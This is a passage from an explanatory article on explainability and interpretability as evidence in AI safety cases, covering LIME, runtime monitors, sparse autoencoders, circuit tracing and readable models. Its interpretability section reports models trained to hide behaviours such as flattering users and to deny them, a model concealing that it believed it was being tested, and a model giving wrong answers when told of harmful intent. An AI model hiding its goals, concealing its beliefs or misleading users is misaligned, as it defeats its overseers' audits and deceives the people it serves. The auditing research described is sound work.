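The result is a specification for a perception network, written without defining a taxiway in pixels. Suppose the plane is far to the right and pointing right. Three of the nine estimates are safe, because each makes the controller turn left, and the other six lead to a violation. One of the safe estimates places the plane near the centre, which an ordinary accuracy test would count as an error even though it is harmless.

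The researchers could not prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because that would require a mathematical model of the camera, the light and the weather. They suggest using the assumption to test the network, or to monitor it while the system runs. The plane's true position is unknown during operation, so the monitor needs an assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. For the nine-estimate version, this assumption has seven states, so checking it takes little computation.

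Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, they calculated the probability that the monitor would detect a violation. As runs got longer, this probability approached 1 for both networks, though more slowly for the more accurate one. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps would be 63%. The monitor therefore replaces unsafe behaviour with interruptions. That is acceptable for a plane on the ground if it can stop safely, but a system in flight would need another safe response. The proof also depends on the simplified model of how the plane moves.

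LIME could show which parts of a taxiway image affected one estimate, but its weights do not show whether the assumption allows a given sequence of estimates.

### What explanations can add to the case

Jia and colleagues argue that explanations can provide useful evidence for a safety case but cannot establish safety on their own. They see explanations as useful mainly for validation, which asks whether the requirements suit the intended use, rather than for verification. In medicine, a ranking of features lets doctors judge whether a model relies on factors that make clinical sense. This check is most useful where nobody has managed to write the requirements down.

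Their example is a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean having to reinsert it urgently, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, scored 0.827. They chose the network and used explanation methods to examine it.

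The researchers also used explanations to investigate the training data. They trained two versions of the network, one with and one without patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, and the two gave different predictions for one test patient. The version trained without those patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator. The researchers then looked for the training records responsible using influence functions, which estimate how much each record affected a prediction. One patient is not enough to show which training set is better, but a difference like this gives engineers something specific to check.

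A sensible-looking ranking from LIME is much weaker evidence than passing 3,000 independent tests. A component that fails 0.2% of the time would pass all 3,000 only about once in 400 attempts. A LIME ranking can give a large weight to a feature that isn't associated with the patient's condition, as with the second skin sensor. And if a reader often misses faults, their approval does little to distinguish a faulty model from a sound one.

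LIME can be more useful for finding reasons to doubt an assumption in an assurance case. Its explanations of the newsgroup classifier included header words. Web pages have no such headers, so there was reason to doubt that the classifier's held-out accuracy would carry over to them. An engineer who saw those words could have collected web pages and measured the difference in accuracy before deployment.

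Goodloe is more sceptical about explanations in general. They can help developers debug a system and investigators understand an accident, but Goodloe does not see how either use improves assurance before deployment. Explanations for users are meant to increase trust, which may be misplaced. This is a fair objection to using explanations as proof of safety, but it is less convincing against using them to find faults, because a fault found before deployment can change the requirements, the tests or the decision to deploy.

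Bensalem and colleagues describe a procedure that gives explanations this more limited role. Engineers first search for wrong decisions and for explanations that conflict with human judgement, and use what they find to improve the model. They start formal verification only when neither search finds more errors. Where verification is not feasible, they estimate reliability from data recorded while the model is in use.

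If a safety case cites LIME, a reviewer needs to know how many inputs the engineers explained, how they chose them, and which kernel width and how many perturbed copies of each input they used. The case should also report how often the people who read the explanations found faults planted in copies of the model. Jia and colleagues add that developers should regenerate the explanations whenever they update the model.

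## Examining a model's inner workings, or building one that can be read

The owner of a neural network can record every number it calculates between input and output. LIME doesn't use these numbers, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from them how the network reaches its answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a comprehensive account of a network's computations, which nobody has produced for a large model. The other way to avoid a black box is to train a model that people can read directly, which works best for data in tables.

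### Changing one step of a calculation

The small XOR network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ is easy to examine. Each input is 1 if its word is present in the text and 0 if it is absent, and $h_1$ is the output of the first ReLU. An engineer who records $h_1$ finds that it is 1 when only the first word is present and 0 otherwise. She guesses that the network uses $h_1$ to detect this case. If so, holding $h_1$ at zero should change the network's output from 1 to 0 when only the first word is present, and leave it unchanged for the other three versions of the text.

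A second network computes $y=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-(x_1-x_2)$ and gives the same output as the first for every input. The table shows what happens when the engineer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at zero in each network.

| Words present | Normal output of both networks | First network, ReLU held at zero | Second network, ReLU held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
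| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The engineer's prediction was right for the first network and would have been wrong for the second. LIME, run on the same altered copies, must give both networks the same weights, because it uses only their outputs. LIME also tests the model, but only by changing its inputs, while her intervention changes one step inside the network to test a specific claim about what that step does.

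A network's mechanism matters because tests cover only some inputs, and knowing how the network reached its answers on those can help predict what it will do on the others. If two networks gave the same output for every input, a user would have no reason to care which one she had.

### Two signals for "green"

In a large network, single neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in an early image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations (the numbers that the neurons output) as a sum of simpler signals:

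$$h\approx\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, $d_i$ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and $a_i$ is the strength of that pattern for the current input, which is zero for most patterns. Researchers call each pattern a feature, although it is a signal inside the network, not an input. They label a signal by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. To suppress it, they reduce $a_i$ and let the rest of the network run as usual.

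Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a signal's label alone is not enough to determine how it affects a model's answer. When researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, it answered "Green". Two of the active signals seemed to represent green, and the texts that activated them looked similar. Suppressing one left the answer unchanged, while suppressing the other changed it to "Red".

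The researchers then examined which later signals A and B feed into. A fed into signals for colour codes in software, where 00FF00 means green, and B fed into signals for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that suppressing A should change the answer if the question asks for the code. When they suppressed A and asked for the code, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

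The second experiment was important because a suppression with no effect is ambiguous. If two signals can each produce the answer alone, suppressing only one changes nothing, just as deleting one word does not change the OR model's output.

To see how often labels mislead, the same researchers collected ten deliberately confusing groups of three to five similar-looking signals. In each group, only one signal changed the answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right signal first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. With only the texts that activate each signal, which are the usual basis for labels, it scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the later signals improved the score to 0.381, and adding the output words that each signal directly promotes improved it to 0.355.

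### Finding the cause of a known failure

Anthropic's earlier *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. A wrong answer misleads the user, whereas a refusal would have made clear that the model was withholding the answer.

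Behavioural tests can measure this drop but not show its cause. The researchers looked at attention, the part of the network that moves information from one place in the text to another. Signals for harm and signals for refusal together drew attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93%. This added no information about the questions, so the model must still have had what it needed to answer most of them. Anthropic asks readers to treat both sets of updates like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

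### Blind tests

Explaining a known failure is easier than finding an unknown one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid admitting to them. An AI agent then investigated each model without knowing which of 14 behaviours it had. The agent could make ten guesses at the end, and succeeded if any was right.

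It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Five tools that read or alter internal signals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for one group of models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from example conversations.

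The most successful tool used a second AI to write many fragments of text for the model to continue, without looking inside the model. It raised the success rate across all 56 models to 58.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of the other tools had revealed useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not separate the evidence from noise or turn it into a guess. A better investigator might therefore succeed more often with the same tools.

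Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect inside a model than behaviours that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied natural ones. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 attempts. Editing the prompt was enough to show that the misleading names caused the mistake.

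Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits, some of which changed the model's behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and some by at most 15. They asked another AI to predict from the original conversation which edits had the larger effect. Giving it any of three tools for reading internal activations did not improve its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

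One of the three tools was a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. They also found that agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

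The difference may arise because the tasks require different information. An auditor looking for a hidden belief can learn a lot from a description that mentions it. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what caused the behaviour, but the tool's descriptions explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change any signals, because it could then nearly have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to reading signals and is not evidence against interventions.

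### How much of the calculation researchers can explain

Suppressing one signal tests only one step, so to trace a whole chain of steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of a language model with a more readable approximation and graphed how its signals lead to an answer. When asked to complete an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model wrote "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, which ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through signals for their first letters to a signal for "DAG".

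Like LIME's linear model, this approximation is a surrogate and may not be faithful to the original model. On varied text, the largest version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next piece of text as the original only 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases, in which the original's prediction had at least 80% confidence. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the surrogate's output match exactly. They compare the corrected surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate at one point and gets worse further away, so an explanation of one prompt may not hold for another.

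A surrogate can match the model exactly on one prompt and still work differently. The researchers checked by changing signals and found that the effects mostly agreed with their graphs. The graphs show what information attention moved but not why, which may explain why the word "National" appears to have had almost no influence in the example. To make a graph readable, the software also removes about nine-tenths of its nodes, so the graph explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour.

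An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "responses" in its brain because the researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. A thousand tests at the usual 5% level produce about 50 false positives when there are no real effects.

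In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Changing a signal in a random network does change its output, so the measurement can be correct even when the interpretation of the signal is false. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. An engineer could start by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network to see whether the results look just as plausible.

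Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to explain a whole network. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis and that most neurons in modern networks are readable without a second model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer, as the two signals for green show.

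Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and now chooses problems where it can measure whether its work helps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss bad behaviour. This narrower work can provide a safety case with evidence about a particular failure or kind of hidden reasoning, but it cannot yet support a claim about everything a large model might do.

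### Explanations in terms of concepts

Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms a doctor would use, such as lesions and blood vessels in a photograph of a retina, rather than patches of pixels. Some methods locate a named concept inside a trained network and measure how strongly the prediction responds to it. A concept bottleneck model instead calculates a score for each concept and makes its prediction from those scores, so a doctor can correct a wrong score and see whether the diagnosis changes.

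Concept names can be misleading. The score for "lesion" might also carry information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to lesions, a problem called concept leakage. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audits concept scores with a method much like LIME. It alters regions of the image, records how each score changes, and fits a surrogate made of decision trees.

The study compared concept scores for retinal images from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model. MedSAM's scores matched the correct locations better, and the surrogate reproduced these scores with an R² of 0.85. The vision-language model's scores were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image damage. The R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the concept scores, so a concept could have a high R² and still play no part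 in a diagnosis.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and banks should not rely on explanation methods. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matched it 90% of the time would be wrong for one person in ten, and the people affected could not tell whose explanation was wrong.

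One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial system.

The first rule shows that sex affects the prediction, and for whom. An auditor testing random pairs of inputs might need hundreds of queries to discover this. People who object to the rule can argue about what the model actually does.

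Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, many models often perform almost equally well, and Rudin argues that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, provide evidence for this. They used additive models, which fit one curve per feature plus a limited number of terms for pairs of features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, these models scored 0.86 at predicting death from pneumonia, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression. At predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the scores were 0.78, 0.77 and 0.75, in the same order.

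The pneumonia model had also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients at risk. LIME might have shown a strange weight for asthma in individual cases. In the additive model, the effect of asthma is a separate term, so an engineer can correct it for all patients at once.

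Readable models do not always do so well. In Jia and colleagues' ventilator study, the neural network scored almost 0.1 higher than logistic regression, which is a large gap for a medical decision. But logistic regression is among the simplest readable models, and a more flexible one might have closed part of the gap. Before choosing a black box, an engineer should train both kinds of model on the task at hand to see how much they differ in performance.

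### Images, language and general models

The usual reply to Rudin is that this argument depends on each column having a consistent meaning. "Number of prior offences" means the same thing in every row, but the top-left pixel of a photograph can show sky in one image and a wolf in the next, so a short list of rules about pixels would be easy to read but useless.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new photograph with examples it has learned, so it can identify a bird by matching the bird's head to the head of a known species. This helps if the network's measure of similarity agrees with the reader's. But a deep network still does the comparing, and it might match two heads because both photographs are blurred.

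Some evidence suggests that ordinary image networks can become more readable without being designed for it. When Cammarata first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, almost none of its neurons were interpretable. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, Cammarata judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is one researcher's assessment of a network that is small by today's standards.

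The reply is much stronger for language models, because no list of rules or sum of curves can write software or answer questions about an arbitrary document. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training, but training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended terms gave mixed results.

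A system can use a large model without relying on it for the final decision. For example, a bank could use a language model to extract an applicant's income, debts and employment history from documents, and a short list of rules to decide on the loan. Applicants could read the rules, and the bank could measure how often the language model extracts the wrong figure by having a person check its output against the documents.
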